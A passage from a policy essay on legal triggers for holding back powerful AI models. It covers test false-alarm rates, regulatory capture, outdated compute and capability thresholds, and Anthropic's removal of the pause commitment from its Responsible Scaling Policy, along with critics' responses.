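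A 30-day hold that lapses unless an official goes to court with evidence would fit that model fairly well, but an open-ended licence requirement would fit it badly. The Kill Switch Act's procedure, in which silence counts as a refusal, would be a poor template for a rule on publication. The constitutional risk therefore favours a short, narrow hold, as does the earlier argument about option value.

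### False alarms, capture and old thresholds

Tests will sometimes stop a model by mistake. In the example, a model with a true success rate of 30% would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts. If the retest requires 20 successes in 40 attempts, the chance of that model passing by luck is below 1%. A false alarm caught by the retest would worry the developer for a week but cause no delay.

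The opposite mistake is more common. A model that succeeds half the time will succeed in fewer than five of ten trials about 38% of the time, so officials should set the trigger below the success rate they fear.

Retesting can't correct false alarms in which the ability is real but nobody would have misused it. In these cases, the hold delays both the developer and defenders who wanted the model by at least 16 days. Giving selected defenders access during the hold reduces the loss to defenders.

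Opponents also suspect closed developers of using safety rules against competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban* accuses Anthropic of this over its proposals on Chinese copying, but endorses its call to test all sufficiently capable models. Congress could reduce the suspicion by letting a developer sell hosted access to a model while its weights are on hold. An open developer would face the same conditions as a closed one for those 30 days and would still earn some income.

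It also matters who runs the tests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The largest developers, which keep their best models closed, would probably dominate it. The proposed Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. That would need money, though perhaps not much by the industry's standards. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust capacity, including regular tests of Chinese models.

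How a threshold becomes outdated depends on what it measures. One based on computing power misses more models as training becomes more efficient. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The diffusion rule and China's draft catalogue both set their limit at 10²⁶ operations.

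A threshold based on ability doesn't have this problem, but the tests become less useful as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR estimate that the length of the mostly software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and find abilities harder to measure as they grow. At that rate, a model would pass a threshold set at ten times today's best result within a year. By then defenders may have fixed the flaws that made the ability dangerous, in which case the rule would hold back models for little benefit.

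AI companies are discussing a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that they adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that this loss does not depend on the later stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve problems. A limit on loss alone could miss hacking skill acquired in that stage.

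A law would have to say who replaces an outdated test and how often. It could also require the tester to score some models on both the old and the new test, so that outsiders can see whether the standard has changed.

### Anthropic drops its pause

A trigger can be removed before it takes effect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first if-then commitment by an AI company. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pause.

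Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but American policy had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

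Competition was the other main reason. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They came to think it was better to admit a constraint than to leave a promise in place that the company would not follow, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

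The critics mostly accept that Anthropic was right to say so openly, but they object that people had relied on the promise. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that breaking it makes it harder for companies to coordinate later with each other and with governments, and makes others less willing to accept sacrifices. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like a sailor tied to the mast. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have existed, but that the company should still answer for breaking it.

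The policy pushed Anthropic to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025, and eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks. In the new version, Anthropic kept those protections but dropped the part of the trigger that might have stopped its business, as one would expect from Kydland and Prescott's argument.

Anthropic could not bind its American competitors, but the US government can do so by law. It can't bind Chinese ones, so any official who wanted to lift a hold could still use that part of Anthropic's reasoning.

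### Making a trigger harder to abandon

The legal form matters most, and a statute would be harder to undo than a company policy or an agency rule. Anthropic's leaders could rewrite their own policy, and the company issued three further versions by 26 May. The diffusion rule lasted four months.

The statute should also be separate from measures with stronger enemies, such as the chip limits that brought down the diffusion rule.

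The party that would lose from a trigger should not decide whether it has been met. That rules out the developer, and it is a reason to keep the testers separate from officials whose job is to promote American AI. The testers would publish the score on a fixed date, and lifting the hold early would require a senior official to give written reasons under their own name.

Exceptions are safer when they are stated openly. Anthropic's escape clause was easy to overlook, and many people thought the pause was firm until the company dropped it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now puts commitments related to competitors in their own appendix. A law could state from the start that a hold ends when an equivalent model is public elsewhere. This would weaken the rule on paper, but officials would not have to abolish it as soon as a Chinese developer released such a model first.

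A trigger also needs organised defenders, like the ones Pierson found behind welfare programmes. Browser makers, hospitals and software maintainers who had used early access to fix their systems would notice if that access stopped. They are few enough to organise, and some of them signed the July letter.
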